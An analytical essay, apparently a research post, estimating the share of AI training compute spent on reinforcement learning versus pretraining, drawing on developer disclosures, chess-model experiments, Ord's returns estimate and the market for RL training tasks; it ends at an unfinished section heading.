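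Composer 2.5 is easier to analyze because Cursor named its base, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts 85% of the model's compute in "additional training and RL" on top of that base. RL's own share is below 85%, because "additional training" includes continued pretraining. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the method for the previous version: next-token training on a large dataset of mostly code, then brief fine-tuning, and then RL on coding tasks. Cursor followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

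Cursor has not said how it divided the 85% between continued pretraining and RL. If the whole model took 100 units of compute, Moonshot's base accounts for 15. For RL to be below parity, Cursor's continued pretraining would have to exceed 35 units, bringing all pretraining above 50. That is more than 2.3 times what Moonshot used for the entire base model and, because the number of active parameters is the same, would require more than 2.3 times as many tokens, most of them code. This seems very unlikely for a stage meant to specialize an existing model. If continued pretraining used as much compute as Moonshot's original training, which would already be a lot, RL's share would be 70%.

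Two details could shift this estimate. Moonshot's 15% may include some RL that Moonshot did itself, which would raise the RL share a little. Cursor also does not say whether it counted FLOP or chip time. If it counted chip time, the RL share in FLOP would be lower. FLOP is more likely, because Cursor could calculate Moonshot's FLOP from the model's size and number of training tokens, while Moonshot's chip time would be much harder to find out.

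Composer 2.5 probably used more compute for RL than for pretraining, but less than the largest training runs used in total. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. If Moonshot trained it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-V3 had 14.8 trillion), the base took 3–6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 15% of all training compute, that puts Composer 2.5's total at 2–4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the 10²⁶ FLOP that Grok 3 exceeded more than a year earlier.

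Cursor also didn't pay for Moonshot's pretraining. A company that starts from a free base model can spend its whole training budget on later stages, so its RL share will be high even if its RL compute is modest by the standards of larger companies. OpenAI and Google have to pay for their own base models, so Cursor's 85% is a poor guide to their shares.

Cursor expects to lose this advantage. It announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the former xAI, using ten times as much total compute. If half of that goes to RL, and RL's share for Composer 2.5 was between 70% and 85%, RL compute will grow about six- or sevenfold while total compute grows tenfold. The argument from 2025 allows for RL compute to grow more slowly than the total, but this is easy to overlook if one assumes that developers pass parity only once.

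(Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. That is a count of tasks and not of compute. The two would match only if the model made as many attempts per task, and each attempt were as long, as before.)

### Reusing a base model raises the RL share

Every model in the table that reached parity seems to have been built on a base model that its developer already had or could download. Part of the reason is arithmetic. The example below gives RL and pretraining compute, in the same arbitrary units, for four releases by an imaginary company that restarts RL from the base for each release.

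| Release | Pretraining behind the model | RL | RL share | New pretraining paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model on base A | 100 | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| Second model on base A | 100 | 10 | 9% | 0 |
| Third model on base A | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| First model on larger base B | 500 | 100 | 17% | 500 |

For the second release, all of the company's new training compute goes to RL, but the model's RL compute is still far below its pretraining compute. A report that a company now uses most of its training compute for RL therefore doesn't show that its models have reached parity. With the fourth release, the RL share drops from 50% to 17%, although the company uses the same amount of RL compute as before. A developer that reaches parity with one model can thus fall below it with a later one, and RL can then grow quickly again by taking a larger share of the total.

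OpenAI is the most important case of a lab reusing a base model. SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of progress in OpenAI's flagship models to post-training and RL alone, all on the GPT-4o base. Greenblatt guesses that o3 had a newer base. If so, not all of that progress was built on GPT-4o, but OpenAI would still have had fewer new bases than releases.

Whether GPT-5 reached parity depends on how much compute o1 used for RL relative to pretraining. Suppose RL compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3, and tenfold again from o3 to GPT-5, as Ord thought possible. If RL on o1 used 1% as much compute as pretraining, GPT-5 would be at parity. If it used 0.1%, RL would make up 9% of GPT-5's combined RL and pretraining compute, and if it used 5%, RL would make up 83%. All three starting levels fit the description of RL on o1 as a small part of training. The second tenfold increase is also uncertain, so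 the real range is wider.

OpenAI's position has probably changed since then. SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that the company had fixed its problems with pretraining and could again use it to improve its models. A larger base model would lower RL's share of training compute unless OpenAI increased RL compute by at least the same factor.

### Anthropic has published other measures of compute

Anthropic released several figures about its compute in 2026, but they do not show whether RL compute has caught up with pretraining. According to its filing for a stock market listing, it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Research and development includes pretraining, RL and the experiments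 for both.

In September, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI companies report three things, including how they allocate compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), about 6% of research and development compute went to safety work during one week in July, and about 12% went to research and development driven by AI. These categories don't separate RL from pretraining, because safety researchers may run RL experiments and AI agents can work on either stage. RL's share of compute could therefore be 10% or 90% with the same reported figures.

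The closest thing to a training figure came in December from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). "Training" would normally include RL. If it does here, RL on most of those models also used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below Josh You's figure for the RL budgets that Amodei had expected. But Kaplan was writing about pretraining, so the figure may cover only that stage and put no limit on RL. Anthropic's largest models could also be exceptions, since Kaplan's figure applies only to "most" models.

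*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is mainly about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text. OpenAI had published its loss curve the month before, and Anthropic responded with one for Claude. Outsiders can therefore see how pretraining has progressed at two of the leading developers over several years. But pretraining loss does not depend on RL, as Kaplan points out, so the curves don't show how much RL came afterwards.

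Independent review has not filled the gap so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The review covered how much AI speeds up research, not how Anthropic divides its training compute. But competitors would plainly like to know what share of a leading model's training compute goes to RL, so a similar rule would probably keep that figure out of a public report.

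Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks AI companies for a simpler disclosure, the total compute used to train each model. A single total would not reveal the RL share, but subtracting the totals for two models built on the same base would show how much their post-training compute differed. If a company reuses its base models as much as OpenAI has, a few totals might be enough to estimate how fast its RL compute is growing.

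### The forecast was right about some developers

Grok 4's RL compute matched its pretraining compute in July 2025, at least in chip time, and it was probably the first model from a leading developer to reach parity. Composer 2.5 almost certainly passed parity in May 2026, and Composer 1.5 did so a few months earlier if the second-hand report is accurate. DeepSeek had not reached parity by December 2025, nor had Qwen by January 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached it either, and Gemini 3 probably had not. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, or Google's more recent ones, have reached parity, and these matter most to the question because the three companies make the strongest models.

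Matching the compute of the largest training runs is a harder test for RL, and Grok 4 is the only model here that plausibly meets it. Josh You was right that RL could reach that scale by 2026. He was wrong, or at least too general, to expect the whole field to converge at one date, because the share of compute that developers used for RL differed by a factor of ten or more at any given time.

None of this evidence yet tests whether growth slows after parity. A test would need at least two measurements of RL compute from the same developer, both made after it passed parity. Cursor comes closest with Composer 1.5 and Composer 2.5, but it changed the base model in between and never disclosed the size of the first one. xAI's chart covers growth up to parity, which should be fast even if growth slows afterward.

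## What split between pretraining and RL gives the best model?

Developers have no particular reason to split compute equally between pretraining and RL. With a fixed budget, a developer should move compute from pretraining to RL until another FLOP of RL would improve the model no more than the FLOP of pretraining it replaces. RL's share of the total could be 10% or 90% at that point.

A simple case shows what the answer depends on. Suppose every tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds $a$ points to a model's score, and every tenfold increase in RL compute adds $b$ points. Doubling the compute in either stage then halves the value of the next FLOP there, and the best split is

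$$\frac{\text{RL compute}}{\text{pretraining compute}} = \frac{b}{a}$$

An equal split is best only if a tenfold increase in compute helps equally in both stages. Toby Ord thinks it helps much less in RL. In the LessWrong version of his essay *How well does RL scale*, he roughly estimates that a million-fold increase in RL compute achieves about as much as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. RL would then need six tenfold increases to match two in pretraining, so $b/a$ would be one third and the best RL share would be 25%. Someone who replied to the essay guessed that RL needs only 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pretraining, which would make the best share 33–40%.

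A developer who misses the best split by a moderate amount needs only a little more total compute to reach the same score. The table shows how much more, using the same simple case.

| RL share chosen | Compute needed if 25% is best | Compute needed if 50% is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8× | 5.0× |
| 9% | 1.1× | 1.7× |
| 25% | 1× | 1.2× |
| 50% | 1.1× | 1× |
| 70% | 1.5× | 1.1× |
| 90% | 3.3× | 1.7× |

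If the best split gives RL 25% of training compute, a developer at 9% and another at parity with pretraining each need only 12–14% more compute to train an equally good model. This may partly explain why companies with very different RL shares could all build strong models in 2025. The exact optimum also has little effect on when the slowdown starts. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it takes only two months to go from a third of pretraining compute to parity.

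### An experiment with chess models

Shen and colleagues measured the best split directly, using models small enough to train many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human chess games, then fine-tuned them and trained them with RL on chess puzzles.

To compare splits, they pretrained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and saved copies at different points. Each copy got the same fine-tuning and then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL. For any total compute budget, they could then see whether more pretraining or more RL gave the better model.

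At small budgets, the best results came from runs with little RL. Starting RL earlier left more compute for it, but not enough to make up for the weaker starting model. As the budget grew, extra pretraining helped less and the best runs used more RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's fraction of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32%. (These fractions also count fine-tuning in the total, so they are slightly lower than RL shares as defined here.)

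Those results are for pass@1, the chance that a single attempt solves the puzzle. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does. In the larger models, it stayed almost flat or fell slightly during RL, and using the same compute for pretraining often raised it more. On hard puzzles, RL raised the probability of some correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong moves that were already likely. The best split therefore depends on whether a developer cares about a single attempt or can use the best of many.

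RL doesn't always have this weakness. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report*, both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts rose during RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found that RL raised pass@32 when they ran it directly on the base model, but lowered it slightly when they had first fine-tuned the model on the same mathematics problems used for RL. Shen and colleagues always fine-tuned first, which could explain some of their pass@16 results.

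### A formula for the best split

Shen and colleagues fitted a formula to their 36 combinations of pretraining and RL:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T) \times (\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R$ is the fraction of puzzles the model solves at the first attempt, and $L$ is its pretraining loss. $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the RL compute. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. When $C_{\text{RL}}$ equals $C_{\text{ref}}$, the bracket is zero and $R$ equals $f(L)$. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds $g(N,T)$ to $R$. For example, if $f(L)$ is 0.30 and $g(N,T)$ is 0.05, the model solves 25% of the puzzles after 10¹⁹ FLOP of RL and 30% after 10²⁰.

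Pretraining affects both $f$ and $g$ in the formula. Lower pretraining loss raises $f$, so the model scores higher at any given amount of RL. More pretraining tokens raise $g$, so the model gains more from each increase in RL compute. The effect on $g$ is small but consistent. With ten times as many pretraining tokens, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more than it otherwise would. A larger model also gains slightly more from RL, but model size matters less than the number of pretraining tokens.

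The researchers used the formula to score splits they had not tried, searching about 400 splits at each of 260 budgets for models of up to 2 billion parameters. The optimal RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did. In the simple case above, a 28% share would mean that a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth about 40% as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

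The predicted score is almost flat around the optimum, so the 28% figure is not precise. The upward trend is more certain, because the whole range of near-optimal splits moves up as the budget grows.

Shen and colleagues counted FLOP, while developers pay for chip time, and RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. But this barely changes how a developer should divide its spending. If each FLOP of RL costs twice as much, the formula implies that the developer should buy about half as many and spend roughly the same amount on RL. An optimal RL share of 28% in FLOP would become about 28% of chip time, but only about 16% of the FLOP.

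The researchers also tested the formula's main relationships on ordinary language. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 copies between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then put each copy through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. As in chess, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. But the researchers tested only one model size and did not work out the best split for language, so the evidence that the optimal RL share rises with the budget comes only from chess.

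### Why the formula does not extend to frontier models

Extending the chess trend to larger models gives estimates that are not very reliable. A straight line through the two fitted optima adds about 7 percentage points to the RL share for each tenfold increase in parameters. On that line, the optimal RL share is about 40% for a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters and reaches 50% at about 900 billion.

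One problem is that the formula assumes the same gain from every tenfold increase in RL compute, while longer RL runs, such as those of Khatri and colleagues, follow an S-shaped curve that flattens near a ceiling. Most of the chess runs stopped well before they would have reached that flattening. With enough RL compute, the formula would predict that the model solves more than 100% of the puzzles. The formula does limit $f(L)$, because pretraining loss cannot fall below a certain floor. At large enough budgets, the split would therefore depend more on these assumptions than on the data.

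Shen and colleagues could estimate the RL ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter model. The ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, and was higher for copies of the model with lower pretraining loss. If larger models behave the same way, a developer whose model is close to its RL ceiling should go back to pretraining, even if RL looked like the better use of compute earlier.

The largest budget in the search was also only 10²¹ FLOP, and xAI's Grok 3 used more than 100,000 times as much. The formula became less accurate even with a small increase in model size. When the researchers fitted it without the 680-million-parameter model and then predicted that model's results, the typical error was about 5 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for each of the smaller models. That error is far larger than the differences between splits near the optimum.

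Chess may also favor RL more than language does. Part of pretraining loss comes from having too little data. Ten times as many tokens cut that part by about 80% in the chess models, whereas the usual estimate for language models implies a cut of just under half. The benefit of extra pretraining data therefore runs out sooner for chess models, so their optimal RL share probably rises faster. Shen and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as predictions for language models.

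Theory doesn't guarantee that the optimal RL share keeps rising either. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) derived the best split for a very simple network that goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and RL. The best RL share can change direction as the budget grows, and it is higher when the worked examples contain more errors. Their network is far simpler than a language model, so this shows only that a trend like the one in chess could reverse.

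### Pretraining makes RL more productive

Cursor found the same link between pretraining and RL in programming. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a test on a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Cursor gave copies of the model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then fine-tuned them and put each through the same RL run. Copies with lower loss before RL earned higher rewards after it.

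This setting was more realistic than chess, but the copies with more pretraining also used more total compute. The test therefore shows that pretraining improves later RL, but not whether Cursor would have gained more by spending the extra compute on RL instead.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) compared training methods at fixed compute, using 100-million-parameter models and artificial arithmetic word problems of controlled difficulty. Some models went straight from pretraining to RL, while others first had "mid-training", which is continued pretraining on problems similar to those in RL. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. At least for these small models, the best use of compute after pretraining was therefore a mixture of the two methods.

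One reason is Erdil's point that a model that rarely succeeds earns few rewards to learn from. In the network that Patel and colleagues studied, an episode earns a reward only if every decision in it is right. With six decisions, a model that gets each one right half the time succeeds in 1 episode out of 64. At 90% accuracy per decision, it succeeds in more than half. Using some compute for next-token training first can therefore avoid many RL episodes that earn no reward.

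### Some skills may require RL

The experiments so far mostly measure one kind of skill, which both pretraining and RL can improve. Frontier models need many skills, and they may learn some of them poorly or not at all from ordinary text. Another reply to Ord's essay on LessWrong argued that most compute could therefore go to RL, even if pretraining gives more improvement per unit of compute on the skills both stages can improve.

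The commenter gave an example for a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP. For skills that both stages can teach, the best RL share might be only 5%. But developers will keep adding RL environments for skills that a model can't learn from natural text, and RL could take 70% of the compute because those skills are more valuable than slight improvements in the others. The commenter also expected each stage to keep at least 10–30% of the compute as long as it could still use more. These numbers illustrate the argument and do not come from measurements.

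Experiments by Zhang and colleagues partly support it. On problems that pretraining had already covered, RL made the model more reliable on the first attempt but did not increase the number it could solve in 128 attempts. On harder problems, where pretraining had left a gap, RL did increase that number, but only when training used problems just beyond what the model could already do.

But even a skill that depends mostly on RL can need a small amount of relevant pretraining data. In another experiment, the researchers varied how often a certain kind of story appeared in the pretraining problems. When it made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL failed to teach the model to solve hard problems set in that kind of story. When it made up 1%, RL succeeded.

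A third way to teach a model a skill is to have it imitate good examples. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on an average of 23 worked solutions per problem, and it beat the RL-trained model when both had 8 or 32 attempts. These examples are expensive if people have to write them, but another model can produce them, as DeepSeek's specialist models did for V3.2. Even if one model must first discover a skill through RL, later models don't all have to learn it that way, which weakens the case for a permanently high RL share.

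The commenter also argued that RL could keep using more compute after pretraining ran out of natural text, which they expected at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Under the common rule of thumb of about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, 10²⁷ FLOP requires about 60 trillion tokens and 10²⁸ FLOP about 180 trillion, or about 4 and 12 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on.

If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year from Grok 3's 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, they will reach that range between about mid-2026 and mid-2028. Beyond that range, a developer could still train a larger model on the same text or repeat the text, but would gain less from each extra FLOP. In the simple case at the start, $a$ would fall and the best RL share would rise. If $a$ fell to a third of its value while $b$ stayed the same, a best RL share of 25% would become 50%.

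This is a better reason than the chess trend to expect a high RL share at frontier companies, because it doesn't require extending a formula over five orders of magnitude. But it depends on RL not running short of suitable tasks first, which Josh You warned might happen.

### RL can start during pretraining

Asking for the best split presupposes that pretraining ends before RL begins, and Bansal and colleagues tested whether it has to. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL on copies saved at different points. For the copy pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. For copies pretrained on 10 billion tokens or more, RL alone matched the usual fine-tuning followed by RL when the fine-tuning used one solution per problem.

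Some early RL runs, started after between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, did not improve the model at all. On harder competition problems, direct RL did worse than fine-tuning until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining. Adding this text increased the gains from RL more than making the model four times as large did. The researchers trained every version until it stopped improving, so the experiment shows how early RL can work but not whether starting early is a good use of compute.

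Bansal and colleagues combined RL and next-token training in one stage. At each step, they averaged an update from RL with one from next-token training on worked solutions, and applied the result. This gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, though pass@1 was lower than with RL alone. If developers trained frontier models this way, pretraining and RL would not be separate stages. RL's share of compute could still be measured, but by training method instead of by stage.

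Other researchers apply RL to the pretraining text itself, which makes even that count harder to interpret. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their version reinforcement pre-training. The model reads the beginning of a text, reasons about what comes next and guesses the next token. It earns a reward of 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with whole sentences. In principle, any text can then become an RL task without anyone writing a problem or a scorer.

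So far this is more a demonstration than a replacement for pretraining. Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason, and trained it on the text of only 4,428 mathematics problems and their solutions. On the hardest tokens to predict, the original model's ordinary next-token predictions were 20.4% accurate, while the trained model reached 23.8% with reasoning.

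The method uses far more compute per token of text than ordinary pretraining. Dong and colleagues generated eight attempts for each token they trained on. If each attempt were 1,000 tokens long, generating and training on them would take 64,000 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, compared with 6 in ordinary pretraining. At that rate, RL on 1.4 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text, would use as much compute as all of its pretraining. A developer could therefore match pretraining compute without giving the model any extra tasks to complete, and a shortage of text would limit RL much less than it limits pretraining.

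## Could weak returns or a shortage of tasks slow RL first?

A developer might scale up RL more slowly even before it runs short of compute, because more RL improves its models too little or because it has too few useful tasks. The best-known argument for weak returns is Ord's November 2025 estimate that RL needs a million-fold increase in compute to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute.

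### How Ord reached a factor of a million

Ord started with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute (the compute used to run the model). Each chart covers roughly a 100-fold increase in compute.

- With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to about 80%.
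- With 100 times as much RL compute, it rose from about 33% to about 66%.

The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take twice as many tenfold increases in compute, or 10,000 times as much. The factor depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the two RL readings gives about 4,000, and an S-shaped curve gives about 10,000.

OpenAI's chart for o3 roughly matches this. The score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold. o1 covers the first three tenfold increases and o3 covers the last. The threefold reduction in tokens from o1 to o3 also fits his rule that ten times the RL compute has about the same effect as three times the inference compute.

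Ord also compared RL with pretraining. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord used estimates by Andy Jones in 2021 and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson in 2023 that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. If matching each tenfold increase in inference compute takes a 100-fold increase in RL compute, matching a 1,000-fold increase takes a million times as much RL compute. For Grok 4, Ord calculated, this would mean replacing each of xAI's 200,000 GPUs with five data centers the size of the original one, and using five years of the world's electricity.

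### The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs

Ord calls the result an educated guess. Both exchange rates are exponents, so a modest error in either changes the answer enormously.

| Tenfold increases in inference that match 100× pretraining | Tenfold increases in RL that match one in inference | RL increase for a GPT-sized step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1,000,000× |
| 3 | 1.5 | 32,000× |
| 3 | 1 | 1,000× |
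| 2 | 2 | 10,000× |
| 2 | 1 | 100× |

The exchange rate between pretraining and inference is the weaker of the two. Jones studied board games, and both estimates are older than reasoning models, which use extra inference much better than earlier language models did.

The rate between RL and inference at least comes from reasoning models, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the data are too limited for strong conclusions. Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points on one company's charts for one competition. Better algorithms can also make the RL line steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute improved scores more than twice as much with the best method as with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If frontier developers have made a similar gain since o3, the factor of a million falls to about a thousand.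 Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the lower figure is only a possibility. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was still a small part of the training cost.

Ord also linked the weak returns to how little a model learns from an outcome reward. He estimated that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a constant inefficiency cannot explain a flatter line. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same result, its line would move to the right on a logarithmic chart, but each tenfold increase in compute would still help just as much. For the line to be flatter, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on.

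Longer attempts could partly explain the weak returns that Ord measured. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the average response grew roughly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. When length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, a plot of score against the logarithm of compute is half as steep as it would be with attempts of constant length. A developer can limit the length of attempts, so part of the weakness may be avoidable, but hard problems often need long attempts.

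Another reply questioned whether RL should be compared with inference at all. Extra inference eventually stops helping, and RL may raise the level at which it stops. GPT-4 would not match GPT-5 however long it ran. Epoch AI agrees that RL lets models solve some tasks that no amount of inference could solve before, and Ord's exchange rate has no meaning for those tasks.

Ord does not dispute that RL has this effect, but much of his concern is about the cost of using it. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model it was probably built on. RL improved the score a little at the same number of tokens, but most of the gain came from reasoning that was about 30 times as long, which adds to the cost of every use. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics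 problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months.

Even if Ord's numbers are right, they don't imply that RL will slow before its compute matches pretraining compute. Returns were just as weak when OpenAI trained o3, and developers kept scaling because a tenfold increase was still cheap. Ord himself expected that another 10- or 100-fold increase might bring one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5. Weak returns matter more after RL compute matches pretraining compute, because the next tenfold increase is then expensive.

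### A single RL run has a ceiling

RL scores cannot keep rising along Ord's straight lines, and Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how they level off. They fitted this S-shaped curve to their runs:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed after the model has used RL compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the fraction at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

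In one comparison, $B$ was about 2 for ScaleRL, the best method. At that value, the model has made 50% of its total gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times, so another tenfold increase would add almost nothing. OpenAI's curve rose across four tenfold increases, so its models were clearly not on a curve this steep. They were probably much larger and trained on more varied tasks.

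The curve applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks. The researchers trained mainly on about 52,000 mathematics problems and added compute by going through the same problems again. Their ceilings therefore show what happens when a developer simply runs RL for longer, and other changes raised the ceiling:

- More precise arithmetic in the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, tested with an earlier version of the method, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.
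- Longer attempts, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed the early gains but led to a higher final score.
- Larger batches also started more slowly and ended higher.
- A larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of its RL compute.

Many other choices mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. Once the researchers had combined their best choices, undoing any one of them usually made little difference to the ceiling.

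The runs were also predictable. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched its results up to 100,000. A developer can therefore predict a plateau and change the model or the tasks instead of paying for training that adds little. This makes weak returns more a reason to redesign an RL run than to give up on RL. However, the evidence comes from small models and test problems much like the training ones, and nobody outside the leading companies knows where the ceilings of frontier models are.

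### Developers can expand the supply of tasks

The compute for generating attempts is the product of four numbers:

$$\text{tasks} \times \text{attempts per task} \times \text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{FLOP per token}$$

A developer can use ten times as much RL compute without ten times as many tasks, by having the model make more or longer attempts at each task or by using a larger model. But repeated attempts at the same tasks lead to the ceiling that Khatri and colleagues found. Tasks also become less useful as the model learns to solve them every time. The researchers got better results when they permanently dropped problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

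Programming tasks are the easiest to produce in bulk because software already comes with tests. SemiAnalysis describes an automated method that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public projects. A language model works out how to install each project. The method then checks that at least one test fails before the change and that all the failing tests pass after it. Only 21,336 tasks remain after filtering, less than 5% of the proposed changes. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on a similar number of coding tasks from GitHub, 24,667.

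A second method creates tasks by breaking working code. A model might add a subtle error or undo an old bug fix, and the result becomes a task if at least one existing test then fails. This can produce many tasks from one project. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, but it did not disclose how much each extra task improved the model.

Tasks outside programming need more human work. A copy of a website, in which a model can practise ordering food or filling in forms, often costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these, according to SemiAnalysis, and can reuse them for later models. For professional work, experts write the tasks and the grading rules. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to do this in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

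Estimates of Anthropic's spending on RL environments vary widely. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimated that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year and that this would grow three- to fivefold into 2026, to a few hundred million at most. Both figures could be right, because the larger one describes a plan and Wing's covers only sellers of coding and computer-use environments.

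The evidence is firmer for the wider market in training data. Mercor, which hires experts to create tasks and grade answers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, according to Qiezi (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes RL environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes (2026), *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Neither Mercor's revenue nor the Chinese developers' spending is broken down into RL environments and other data.

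These sums are small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, so even $1 billion a year for environments would equal only about 6% of its compute spending. Leading developers can afford many more tasks. It is less clear whether their suppliers can make enough good ones, since Mercor's revenue grew much more slowly than RL compute did in 2025.

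The quality of tasks may limit RL more than their quantity. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about China's data companies, reports that Chinese developers have started to measure how much purchased data improves their models and to blacklist suppliers of messy data. It also reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and that a spot check of 138 tasks found substantial flaws in 59.4% of them. Developers build many training tasks from the same kind of material. If those tasks have similar flaws, RL will reward some wrong solutions and reject some correct ones.

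Mechanize, which sells RL environments, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay much more per task. It assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 of compute per task in each training run. Five runs would bring that to $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on the task itself makes little sense.

The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and some of its inputs look high. It takes the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16, which would reduce the total to $600. The price per token also looks like what customers pay rather than a developer's cost of running its own model. Still, the reasoning holds at lower prices. As RL uses more compute per task, a developer can justify paying more for each task, and that spending helps to supply the tasks that growth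 in RL compute requires.

A shortage of tasks could still slow RL in areas where success is hard to score, but there is little sign so far that it has stopped growth overall. According to Globaia's summary of METR's October 2026 assessment, METR saw no clear bottleneck in data, compute or algorithms at Anthropic over the following 12 months, although its view changed several times and it may have missed something.

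### Long attempts and experiments take time

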